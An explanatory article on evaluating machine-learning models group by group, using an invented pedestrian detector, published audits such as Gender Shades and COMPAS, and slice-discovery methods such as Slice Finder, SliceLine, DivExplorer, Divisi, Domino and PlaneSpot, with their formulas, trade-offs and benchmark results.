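# Explaining a model by dividing its inputs into groups: methods and limits

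## What it means to explain a model group by group

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers collect a training set of inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those answers. The trained model then gives outputs for inputs nobody has labelled. It may hold millions of numbers, and a person who reads them will not learn when to rely on the model.

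To test a model, engineers run it on a test set, a second collection of inputs with known answers. The share of outputs that are right is the model's average score. Deep networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes, so a score on training examples would reveal little about how the model performs on new ones. A tester therefore needs held-out data, meaning data that nobody used to train the model or to find the groups.

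Explaining a model group by group means dividing its inputs into groups that share attributes, such as night images in the rain, and stating how the model behaves in each. The explanation is for the operator, who uses or supervises the model and must decide when to rely on it. An American military research programme on machines that report their own competence was also meant to help operators. Similarly, in medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age, as *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) points out. For models, this practice is called per-group, or disaggregated, evaluation. In the standard form, the tester sorts the test data into groups and computes a separate score for each, as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024)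 describes before proposing a refinement.

### A pedestrian detector in four conditions

In a hypothetical example, a detector takes one image from a car's front camera and reports whether a pedestrian is in view. Testers run it on 10,000 held-out images and sort them by light and weather.

| Condition | Images | Right | Score | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 7,000 | 6,860 | 98% | −1.8 |
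| Rainy day | 1,500 | 1,425 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Dry night | 1,300 | 1,196 | 92% | 4.2 |
| Rainy night | 200 | 140 | 70% | 26.2 |
| All images | 10,000 | 9,621 | 96.2% | 0 |

An operator can't tell from the 96.2% average how well the detector works on wet nights. Wet-night images make up only 2% of the test set, so they hardly affect the average. If the detector had failed on all 200 of them, it would still have scored 94.8% overall. Real detectors show the same effect. *DPFT* (2024), a paper on combining cameras with radar, reports that the camera-only detector scored 9.8 by day and 3.0 at night, but 8.9 overall. The average also applies only to the test set's mix of conditions. A delivery firm that drives only at night, half the time in rain, should expect about 81% from the invented detector, which it can work out from the group scores but not from the average.

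Each of the four conditions is a group, a set of inputs that share stated attributes. Other writers use the terms slice, subgroup, cohort or segment, and Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* treats several such terms as largely interchangeable. The words "rainy night" are the group description, which specifies which inputs belong. One could also specify a group by listing its members, and *ReasonX* (2026) distinguishes a group as a set of cases from a group as a set of conditions. A list alone doesn't help an operator tell whether tonight's image belongs to the group, because the image is not on it. With the description, the operator can check whether it is dark and raining.

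The performance gap is the average score on all the data minus the average score on the group:

$$\text{gap}(G) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the output for image $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, $N$ is the number of test images, and $|G|$ is the number in the group. A positive gap means the model does worse in the group than overall. Some papers count errors and reverse the subtraction, which gives the same gap. *GH-ESD* (2025), for instance, gives the traditional definition of a weak group as one whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5 points, only rainy nights count as weak, but lowering it to 4 adds dry nights.

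The overall average includes the group itself, which shrinks the gap for large groups. Dry days score 1.8 points above the overall average but 6 points above all the other images taken together. Some researchers use a different baseline, as Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) do in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, where they report losses as a percentage of the clear-weather score. With dry days as that baseline, the rainy-night loss in the example is 29% (28 points out of 98). Readers therefore need to check the baseline before comparing gaps from different papers.

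A group is a regime if one statement about the model's behaviour fits roughly the whole of it. "Night" is a group but hardly a regime, because the overall score of 89.1% on its 1,500 images describes neither the dry nights nor the wet ones. Separate figures for rain and darkness would not describe the wet nights either. Rain lowers the detector's score by 3 points by day and darkness lowers it by 6 points in dry weather, so adding the two effects gives a prediction of 89% for a rainy night, but the actual score is 70%.

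### Between one prediction and the whole model

Researchers commonly sort explanations into local and global ones. A local explanation deals with a single output, such as why the detector missed a particular man at a particular crossing, and a global one deals with the model as a whole. Britton (2019) illustrates both in *VINE* with a model that predicts daily ridership for a bike-sharing scheme. A global explanation might be that warm weather increases ridership. This is a simplification, since temperature may not matter at all on days of pouring rain. A local explanation might be that ridership on one day would have been 10% higher without rain, but this doesn't explain the prediction for any other day. Britton argues that no data scientist could realistically debug a model from local explanations of ten records out of 100,000.

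A group explanation falls between a global explanation of the whole model and a local explanation of a single prediction. For example, temperature might increase ridership at weekends and matter less on weekdays. Britton calls this a regional explanation. Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) argue in *GLEAMS* that global explanations are often either too simple to be reliable or too complex. They therefore divide the input space and fit a simple model in each part.

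An operator who knows the 70% figure for rainy nights still cannot tell whether the detector will see the person now stepping off the kerb. But the group figure is more useful than either extreme for deciding whether to drive at all, or how closely to watch the road.

### How often, what, and by which rule

"On rainy nights the detector is right 70% of the time" describes performance, and a tester needs the correct answers to establish it. "On rainy nights the detector seldom reports a pedestrian" describes output, which a tester can count without the correct answers. "The detector reports a pedestrian only where the image contains a bright upright shape" gives a rule that the detector appears to follow, which a person could use to predict its output on new images.

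Two models can have nearly the same performance score on a group of inputs but produce different outputs. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. At night, YOLOv8n and Faster R-CNN had almost the same detection score for people, about 0.31 out of 1. YOLOv8n found only a quarter of the people in the scenes, but 73% of its reports were correct. Faster R-CNN found 39% of the people, but only 31% of its reports were correct. A car relying on Faster R-CNN would therefore be less likely to miss a pedestrian but more likely to brake when nobody is there.

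Such figures depend partly on how confident a detector must be before a report counts. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) scored eight pedestrian detectors at several confidence thresholds. One, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% of pedestrians when every report counted and 10.8% when only reports with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. Even a plain statement of how often a model is right therefore needs to include the setting used to measure it.

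The standard example of an apparent rule comes from medicine. Stanford AI Lab describes how models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays came to depend on the presence of a chest drain, a device that doctors typically insert as treatment. The models often missed a collapsed lung when there was no drain. The rule "reports a collapsed lung if there is a drain" summarises their behaviour on X-rays with and without a drain, and a doctor can see from it that the models are weakest on patients who have not been treated yet.

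None of these statements shows what inside the model causes its outputs. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) separate the "what" of a problem, the relation between inputs and outputs, from the "how", which includes the cues a system bases its prediction on. A group-by-group explanation is based on inputs and outputs. Even an apparent rule that fits every test image may differ from what the model computes, because two models that work quite differently inside can give identical outputs on the same test set.

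A gap between groups also doesn't identify which feature of the group causes it. *DPFT* explains its night-time losses by noting that cameras need light and that 63% of the scenes in the data were daytime scenes, which left the detector fewer night scenes to learn from. The radar-only version also fell, from 36.9 to 29.1, although radar does not depend on light, which suggests that darkness is not the only cause. Weather raises the same difficulty. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a driving scene counts as rainy if its text description contains the word "rain", and the rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. A tester can rule out some rival explanations by holding an attribute fixed. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who compared pedestrians by posture, repeated every comparison on those at least 110 pixels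 tall to check that differences between postures were not due to size.

A gap between groups is not necessarily a defect of the model. Rainy nights, for example, may be hard for any camera. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible in every group will generally score differently across them, because their data differ.

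Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that most methods for describing the groups where a model does poorly only approximate the source of the errors, because they use a separate language model to write the description. They instead use a model that first predicts concepts a person understands, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a lesion, and computes its answer from those. A researcher can change one concept and see how the answer changes, which reveals at least part of the cause of an error. This works only because the designers built the model to compute its answer from such concepts.

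An operator can often act on a difference between groups without knowing its cause. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that the systems were associated with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but made no difference at night on unlit roads. Track tests of eight small SUVs did not explain why, since no single type of sensor did better in the dark and good headlights showed no clear benefit. A driver could still watch more carefully on unlit roads at night.

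### Four demands on a good account

A good account is true of new data, complete, simple and usable. These criteria resemble those that Mucsányi and colleagues give for explanations in general, which include soundness, generality, simplicity and relevance to the user's goal.

Whether a statement holds on new data comes first, because the operator cares about future rainy nights, not the 200 test images. A statement can also stop being true over time. The crash study covered cars of model years 2017 to 2020. A later news item, AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, reports tests by the motorists' association AAA in which such systems avoided none of the night-time impacts in 2019 and 60% in 2025.

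A complete account covers the conditions that the operator will meet and omits no large difference in behaviour. The invented table has no row for fog or snow, and guessing would be unwise. Compared with clear weather, the detectors of Mahin and colleagues lost at most 3% of their score in fog, 16% to 24% in snow and 50% to 63% at night. (The clear scenes came from a different image collection, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with weather.)

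A simple account has few statements and short descriptions. To be usable, it must also name groups that the operator can recognise in time and has reason to care about. Stanford AI Lab's search found an image classifier that seemed to struggle with racing cars. That weakness would matter to a Formula 1 broadcaster, but much less to a company that builds self-driving taxis.

The table below compares four accounts of the detector to illustrate how simplicity conflicts with completeness. The error is the absolute difference between an account's score for a condition and the actual score, before rounding. The average is over all 10,000 images.

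| Account | Statements | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 96% of the time | 1 | 2.5 | 26.2 |
| 97% by day, 89% at night | 2 | 1.5 | 19.1 |
| 70% on rainy nights, 97% otherwise | 2 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| One score for each of the four conditions | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two accounts with two statements are equally simple. The split into day and night is closer on average, but a driver who trusts it will expect 89% on a rainy night and get 70%. The account that singles out rainy nights is slightly worse for most images but much safer, although it would make a driver somewhat overconfident on dry nights.

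Four statements reproduce the test results exactly, but only for these four conditions. If the tester also records whether the street is lit and whether the pedestrian is near or far, the four groups become sixteen, and the 200 rainy-night images are split into groups of 50 on average. A driver will not remember sixteen scores. The scores also become less dependable because, as *HiBug2* (2025) observes, results from larger groups are more likely to hold for unseen data. *Incremental XAI* (2024) tries to reduce how much the user must learn with each split by dividing the inputs with a condition on one attribute at a time and keeping the same attributes in every part's explanation.

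## Groups built from recorded attributes

The most direct way to form groups is to choose them before the test, using attributes that somebody has recorded for every input. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades*, their 2018 study of three commercial programs that label the face in a photograph as male or female. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and recorded each person's gender and whether their skin was lighter or darker. Microsoft's program had these error rates:

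| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 20.8% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Lighter skin | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| All | 10.7% | 2.6% | 6.3% |

The program's highest error rate for any group is 10.7% when the portraits are sorted by gender alone and 12.9% when they are sorted by skin tone alone. Only sorting by both shows that it was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women. The programs from IBM and Face++ were wrong about roughly 35% of darker-skinned women, and none of the three was wrong about more than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

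Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, after the companies had seen the first results, and published their findings in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that reporting the group's high error rate helped to reduce it, but only at the companies named in the first study.

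Both audits relied on researchers who knew which attributes to cross. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, point out that practitioners often don't know enough to list every important weak group in advance, even after working with the data for a long time. A program can go through the combinations instead.

### The number of candidates

Suppose each input carries 20 yes/no attributes. A single condition, such as "rain" or "no rain", gives 20 × 2 = 40 groups. There are 190 pairs of attributes with four combinations each, which adds 760 groups, and 1,140 triples with eight combinations each, which adds 9,120. With up to three conditions there are therefore 9,920 candidates. For $m$ attributes with $v$ values each and at most $L$ conditions, the number is

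$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}\binom{m}{k}v^{k}$$

*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) notes that 100 yes/no attributes give more than 1.3 million possible groups when each group is defined by up to three conditions. Without a limit on the number of conditions, even 20 attributes give about 3.5 billion groups, many of them empty.

The search programs below all start from a table with one row per input, one column per attribute, and a column for the model's error on that input. They differ in how they rank groups and which candidates they skip.

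### Slice Finder and its stopping rule

Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder, which arranges candidate groups in a lattice. The whole dataset is at the top, groups with one condition are on the first level below it, those with two conditions on the second, and so on. Lines connect each group to the groups that contain it, so "rainy night" is on the second level, below both "rain" and "night".

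The program compares each group with the rest of the data rather than with the overall average, which includes the group itself and so would shrink the gap for a large group. In one example from Chung and colleagues, a model predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its log loss, an error measure that penalises confident wrong answers most, is 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, a gap of 0.19.

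Slice Finder then divides the difference by the spread of the individual losses, which gives the effect size:

$$\phi=\sqrt{2}\;\frac{\bar e_S-\bar e_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here $\bar e_S$ is the average loss in group $S$, $\bar e_{S'}$ is the average loss in the rest of the data, and the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the losses. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

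The user sets a threshold $T$ for the effect size and a number $k$ of groups to return. The search then runs as follows:

1. Compute the effect size of every group with one condition, and keep those that reach $T$.
2. Put the groups that remain in order, with larger groups first and, among equals, those with the larger effect size.
3. Test each in turn for whether chance could explain the difference, with a correction for testing many groups, and report those that pass.
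4. Add one more condition to every group not reported, skip any combination that lies inside a group already reported, and repeat.
5. Stop when $k$ groups are on the list or no candidates remain.

Because the search goes down one level at a time, groups with short descriptions always come before groups with long ones. This suits an operator, who has to remember the description, but it can hide a smaller group with a larger effect size. Take the invented pedestrian detector from the previous section, and count a wrong output as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. The effect size is then 0.34 for night, 0.22 for rain and 0.77 for rainy nights. With $T$ at 0.3, Slice Finder reports "night" on the first level and skips "rainy night", which lies inside it, so the user never learns of the group where the detector fails on 30% of images. With $T$ at 0.4, "night" no longer qualifies, and Slice Finder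 finds "rainy night" on the second level.

Chung and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a narrower group is smaller and takes more words to describe. They also provide a slider for trying several values of $T$, but a user who is satisfied with the first list has no reason to move it.

To create a test with known answers, they flipped half the labels in randomly chosen groups. The lattice search recovered these groups more accurately than a decision tree, which splits the data into non-overlapping parts, and much more accurately than clustering. On the census data, the largest weak group the lattice search found was married people, with 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58. The decision tree also began with married people, but its second group took four conditions to describe and had seven members.

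### Scoring error against size

Chung and colleagues considered ranking groups by a weighted sum of size and loss. They rejected it because a user can hardly know how to weigh one against the other. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, chose such a sum all the same, arguing that Slice Finder's rule may hide the groups with the largest errors. Their score for a group $S$ is

$$sc(S)=\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

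where $\bar e$ is the average error on all $n$ inputs and $|S|$ is the size of the group. The first bracket grows as the group's error rate rises above the average, and the second grows as the group gets smaller. The user picks the weight $\alpha$, and only groups with a positive score count. The choice matters a good deal, as the scores for the pedestrian detector show.

| Group | Images | Wrong | Effect size | Score, α = 0.8 | Score, α = 0.95 |
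|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 1,500 | 10.9% | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| Rain | 1,700 | 7.9% | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Dry night | 1,300 | 8.0% | 0.21 | −0.45 | 0.72 |
| Rainy night | 200 | 30.0% | 0.77 | −4.27 | 4.12 |

With the weight at 0.8, the only weak group is "night", and at 0.95 "rainy night" ranks first by a wide margin. The top group changes at about 0.90. At 0.5, which sounds like an even balance, no group can score above zero, because it would need to contain more errors than the whole dataset. Sagadeeva and Boehm use 0.95 in most of their experiments. Chung and colleagues were right that the weight is hard to set by intuition, but a tester can run the search at several values and compare the lists of groups.

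The score lets SliceLine find the true top groups without examining every candidate. Adding a condition can only remove inputs, so a group never has more inputs or more total errors than any broader group that contains it, though its average error can be higher or lower. SliceLine uses these limits to calculate the highest score a group could have. For example, rain covers 1,700 images with 135 errors and night covers 1,500 images with 164 errors, so rainy nights can include at most 135 errors. At α = 0.95, the highest possible score for rainy nights is 20.5, which would require the group to be exactly 135 images, all of them errors. That score is high enough that SliceLine has to examine the group.

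SliceLine drops a candidate group and everything below it in the lattice if the group's best possible score is zero or less, or no better than the score of the last group on the current top list. It does the same when a group is smaller than a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 inputs, whichever is larger. No good candidate is lost this way because, as *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) notes, every narrower group would also meet the condition for removal. That paper describes the procedure for image attributes such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden from view.

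How much this saves depends on the data. On census data with 14 attributes, Sagadeeva and Boehm could run the search until no candidates remained. On data with strongly correlated attributes, combinations of many conditions still covered large groups, so they had to stop at three or four conditions. In those cases, the search is guaranteed to find the worst groups only among those described by at most that many conditions.

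### Every group above a minimum size

Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Looking for Trouble*, object to any search that stops at the first bad group, since the scores of the groups inside it can't be reliably inferred from its own. Their program, DivExplorer, measures every group above a minimum size. It builds on frequent-pattern mining, a family of algorithms that find combinations of items that often occur together, such as goods in shopping baskets. These algorithms are fast because a combination can be frequent only if all its parts are. DivExplorer counts the model's errors for each combination as well as how often the combination occurs. According to *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), which uses the same technique, computing the results for 100,000 groups takes about a dozen seconds.

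The method computes each group's divergence, which is the rate of some outcome in the group minus the rate in all the data. Pastor and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial system that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the system wrongly rated 8.8% as high risk. For African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three earlier offences, this rate was 30.8%, a divergence of 22 points. Adding a condition can also reduce the divergence, which was 6.2 points for African-American men as a whole but 0.9 for those with no earlier offences.

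DivExplorer measures how much each condition in a four-condition group matters by using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The method adds the conditions in every possible order and averages the changes in divergence that each one makes. In the pedestrian example, rain raises the error rate by 4.2 points when added first and by 19.1 points when added after night, so its share is 11.6 points. Night adds 7.1 or 22.1 points, so its share is 14.6. The two shares add up to the full 26.2-point gap. In the COMPAS group, the number of earlier offences had the largest share, race came second, and sex contributed little.

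The shares can mislead when attributes are correlated. If two conditions always hold for the same people, each gets half the share it would have had alone, so an important attribute may look minor because the table records it twice. Pastor and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out any group whose divergence barely changes when one condition is removed.

Pastor and colleagues also built an artificial dataset, with 50,000 rows and ten random yes/no attributes, to show why combinations need testing. They planted errors only where the first three attributes had the same value. None of the three stood out on its own, and several unrelated attributes had larger divergences by chance. The three did stand out when the researchers averaged each attribute's effect over all the groups it could join. A search that subdivides only the groups that already look bad would miss such a fault. Slice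 Finder does not have this limitation, because it adds conditions to the groups that look acceptable.

### Searching from a sample

Measuring every large group becomes slow or exhausts memory when the table has thousands of columns. Divisi, the program by Sivaraman and colleagues, is faster but loses the guarantee. It picks rows at random, 100 by default, and considers only groups that contain at least one of them. For each of these rows, it scores every condition the row meets and keeps the best 50. It then extends those with a second condition the row also meets, keeps the best 50 again, and continues up to three conditions.

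Sampling works because a group that covers a share $p$ of the data has a probability $1-(1-p)^n$ of appearing at least once in $n$ random rows, however large the dataset is. Rainy nights are 2% of the pedestrian images, so 100 rows have an 87% chance of including one, and 20 rows have a 33% chance. The user can also sample only the rows where the model was wrong. Rainy nights account for 60 of the detector's 379 errors, so 20 rows drawn from the errors have a 97% chance of including one. Keeping only the best 50 is a separate risk. With thousands of attributes, a fault like the one in the artificial data could drop out early because none of its conditions looks bad alone.

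Sivaraman and colleagues compared the groups that Divisi returned with those from exhaustive searches. Divisi recovered more of the exhaustive searches' groups when it sampled more rows or when the groups were larger. It was about as fast as a lattice search on two datasets with 12 and 22 attributes, and up to a hundred times faster on 200,000 reviews with 2,000 attributes. The frequent-pattern method ran out of memory on the reviews.

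They also watched 13 data scientists use Divisi for about an hour each on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. The participants looked for kinds of passenger who tended to be dissatisfied, and then for kinds whose satisfaction a model often predicted wrongly. Eight said Divisi made it easier and faster to narrow down which variables to examine. Four had expected delays to be a main source of dissatisfaction, but delays seldom appeared in the groups Divisi returned. Most participants tested the groups by editing them, for example by switching off a condition to see whether the rate changed.

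The study did not compare Divisi with another tool, and the researchers supplied the data. The study is good evidence that practitioners can work with this kind of search and that the search leads them to groups they would not have tried. It leaves open whether they find more real weaknesses or build better models afterwards. Five participants wondered whether some of the attributes were there by chance or because of a misleading correlation, and Divisi had no feature for checking this.

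### Cut points, overlap and missing columns

All four programs need attributes with a limited number of values, so someone has to divide numeric attributes such as age or time of day into ranges. Suppose a detector's test images are spread evenly from noon to midnight, and it is wrong on 20% of those taken between five and seven in the evening, when the sun is low, and on 2% of the rest. If the tester divides the day at six o'clock, both halves have an error rate of 5%, the same as the overall rate, and no search will find the problem. Hourly ranges would show the 20% error rate in the two hours from five to seven.

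Pastor and colleagues prove that when a range is split, at least one part has a divergence at least as far from zero as that of the whole range, because the whole range's divergence is a weighted average of its parts' divergences. In the COMPAS data, splitting "more than three earlier offences" into four to seven and more than seven showed a larger divergence in the second part. But finer ranges hold fewer inputs, so more groups fall below the minimum size once the program combines the ranges with other attributes. Combining few of a number's values into ranges produces odd groups. One of Slice Finder's top five results on the census data was the 94 people with a capital gain of exactly 3,103.

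How an attribute's values are divided also affects whether people can use the resulting groups. For the airline study, Sivaraman and colleagues reduced five-point ratings to "not satisfied", "neutral" and "satisfied". Four participants found the groups with "neutral" ratings hard to act on and wanted to remove that value or merge it with another.

Groups can also overlap. For the census data, Slice Finder listed married people, husbands and wives as three separate groups, although they are largely the same people. The error counts of overlapping groups cannot simply be added. The detector makes 164 errors at night and 135 in rain, but only 239 in the two together, because 60 errors occur on rainy nights and count in both groups. An operator also has two accuracy figures for a rainy-night image, 89% for "night" and 92% for "rain". Divisi draws a map of the data that shows which inputs each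 group covers. Nine of the 13 participants used it, and six of those nine removed groups that covered nearly the same passengers. One went from five groups to three without losing coverage. Six of the 13 found the map difficult at first.

The minimum size keeps the search fast and excludes groups too small to measure well, but it can also exclude most of the attribute values in the table. In a dataset of 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo, Sagadeeva and Boehm counted 75.6 million distinct attribute values, of which 209 met the 1% minimum. Pastor and colleagues set the minimum at 10% for their main COMPAS results. A 10% minimum would exclude rainy nights from a search of the pedestrian images, and searches generally miss rare failures for the same reason.

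No search setting helps if the attribute that matters is not in the table. A search over weather and time of day can't find that a detector fails on unlit roads, because the table has no column for street lighting. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, name this dependence on available features as a main limit of the traditional approach, and *AttributionScanner* (2024) adds that the extra labels needed are often expensive. A column is also of little use if nobody knows what it means. On a set of credit-card transactions, Slice Finder's top result was a range of V14, a variable whose real name the data's publishers had withheld.

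For text, an analyst can easily produce columns by recording which words occur. Sivaraman and colleagues did this for requests to language models, using 5,000 clusters of related words as attributes. The dataset they used had two responses to each request, each with a safety label. Both responses were labelled unsafe for 84% of requests that mentioned both law and enforcement personnel, compared with 80% for the words for enforcement personnel alone and 52% for the words for law alone. The choice of clusters limits what such a search can find, as the choice of ranges does for numbers. Photographs are harder still, because the time and place a camera may store don't describe what is in the picture, such as whether the pedestrian is carrying an umbrella.

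## Groups found by clustering images or texts

A program can search for weak groups without a table of attributes if it can measure how alike two inputs are. A neural network first turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar photographs lie close together. The program then looks for regions where the model makes many errors. If the pedestrian detector often misses people under umbrellas, and the network places those photographs near one another, the misses form a cluster. A person looking through the cluster can then notice the umbrellas. Researchers call this automatic search "slice discovery".

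The search assumes that inputs which fail for the same reason lie close together in the embedding. It can work without anyone naming the reason in advance, but only if the embedding captures information about that reason.

### How Domino forms a group

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) presented *Domino*, a program that researchers still compare new ones against. For everyday photographs, Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP's training places an image near the text that describes it, so two photographs of umbrellas can lie close together even if the umbrellas differ in colour and angle. CLIP would probably represent chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity poorly, so the researchers trained similar networks on those inputs and the doctors' reports about them.

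Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of groups and estimates how likely each input is to belong to each group. An ordinary mixture model would use only the embedding, and it might return a tidy group of umbrella photographs in which the detector does perfectly well. Domino also uses each input's correct label and the model's prediction. It looks for the groups that maximise

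$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $P(S_j)$ is the share of the data in group $j$. The second term is high when the embedding $z_i$ lies near the centre of the group. The last two terms are high when the input's label $y_i$ and the model's prediction $\hat y_i$ are common in the group. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the weight of labels and predictions relative to the embedding.

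The exponent matters because an embedding contains many numbers. Suppose two groups of equal size contain only images with a pedestrian, and the detector misses 10% of them in group A and 90% in group B. For one image with a missed pedestrian, each of the 128 numbers in its embedding is 10% more likely in A than in B. Multiplied together, these differences favour A by about 200,000 to one. The miss favours B by only nine to one, so with $\gamma$ at 1 the image goes to A. With $\gamma$ at 10, the odds from the miss become $9^{10}$ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one, and the image goes to B.

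Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10 in their experiments. A high value gives groups in which the model makes many errors but whose members may have little in common, while a low value gives groups whose members look alike but in which the model may do well. They advise users to lower $\gamma$ when the groups seem incoherent and to raise it when the model does well in them, so someone has to judge the result by eye, as with the weight in SliceLine.

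Domino fits 25 groups and returns those whose predictions differ most from the labels. Because it uses the label and the prediction rather than a single error score, it tends to keep false alarms and misses in separate groups. Finally, it attaches a phrase to each group.

### Tests with planted groups

To measure how often such a search succeeds, researchers need models with weaknesses that they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues made 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one planted group in which the model's accuracy was more than ten points lower. They planted the groups in three ways:

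- They made one kind of image rare, at 1% to 10% of its class.
- They tied the answer to another attribute, as with chest drains and collapsed lungs, so that the model did badly wherever the two came apart.
- They gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of one kind of image.

Of the test cases, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity.

Domino found the planted group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On the rare and mislabelled groups in photographs, an average of 64% of its ten most typical images came from the planted group, about twice the share for the next-best method. But on the groups with a tied attribute, Domino did worse than a baseline that sorted the images by correct label and prediction. In the chest-drain example, a list of the collapsed lungs that the model misses is already close to the planted group.

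*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, a simpler search method based on the idea that clustering is easier with fewer numbers. PlaneSpot takes the numbers that the classifier computes just before its answer and compresses them to two, using a technique that biologists had used to tell cell types apart. It adds the classifier's confidence in the right answer as a third number, clusters the images, and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. In the invented detector's results, this rule would rank "rainy night" (30% × 60 = 18.0) just ahead of "night" (10.9% × 164 = 17.9).

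The researchers also built a stricter benchmark, SpotCheck, in which a classifier detects whether a computer-drawn image of shapes contains a square. To plant a blind spot, they gave wrong labels to every training image with a certain combination of features, such as a blue circle beside a striped square. The resulting classifiers were right on about 99% of other images but on almost none in the blind spots. Since the researchers controlled everything in the drawings, they knew every blind spot and could count both the ones a method found and the ones it reported incorrectly.

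They tested 100 such classifiers, each with one to three blind spots. A returned group counted as part of a blind spot if at least 80% of its images belonged there, and a blind spot counted as found if such groups covered at least 80% of it. For a second test, on photographs of animals and other everyday scenes, they lowered both limits to 50%. They included two earlier programs, Spotlight (which looks for regions of high loss) and Barlow (which uses a decision tree).

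| Program | Blind spots found, drawings | False leads, drawings | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot did best on both, but its lead over Domino on photographs is uncertain because each of those figures has a standard error of five points. All four programs found far fewer blind spots in photographs, even with the easier limits. They also found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had several, often because they merged two into one group. Plumb and colleagues point out that earlier tests had mostly used models with a single planted weakness, which probably made the methods look better than they are.

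### Measuring coherence without labels

A tester with a real model has no planted groups to compare with. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* therefore proposes a measure of coherence that needs no group labels. It links every input to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. The compactness of a group $S$ is the average number of links from a member to other members:

$$MC(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}$$

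where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if input $j$ is among the ten nearest neighbours of input $i$, and 0 otherwise. If each of the 200 rainy-night images had six of its ten nearest neighbours among the other 199, the group would have a compactness of 6.

The paper's program, MCSD, looks directly for a group with high losses and high compactness. It gives each input a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i l_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

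where $l_i$ is the model's loss on input $i$. The user limits the size of the group, to 1% or 5% of the data in the experiments, and sets the value of coherence with $\lambda$. One test used a model that recognises blond hair in portraits of celebrities. On all blond people it was right 76.4% of the time. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, MCSD returned a group in which the model was right 18% of the time, with a compactness of 3.7. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 more than doubled the compactness, to 8.1, but also raised the accuracy to 34%. This is the same trade that Domino makes with $\gamma$, though here the user can read both sides of it as numbers.

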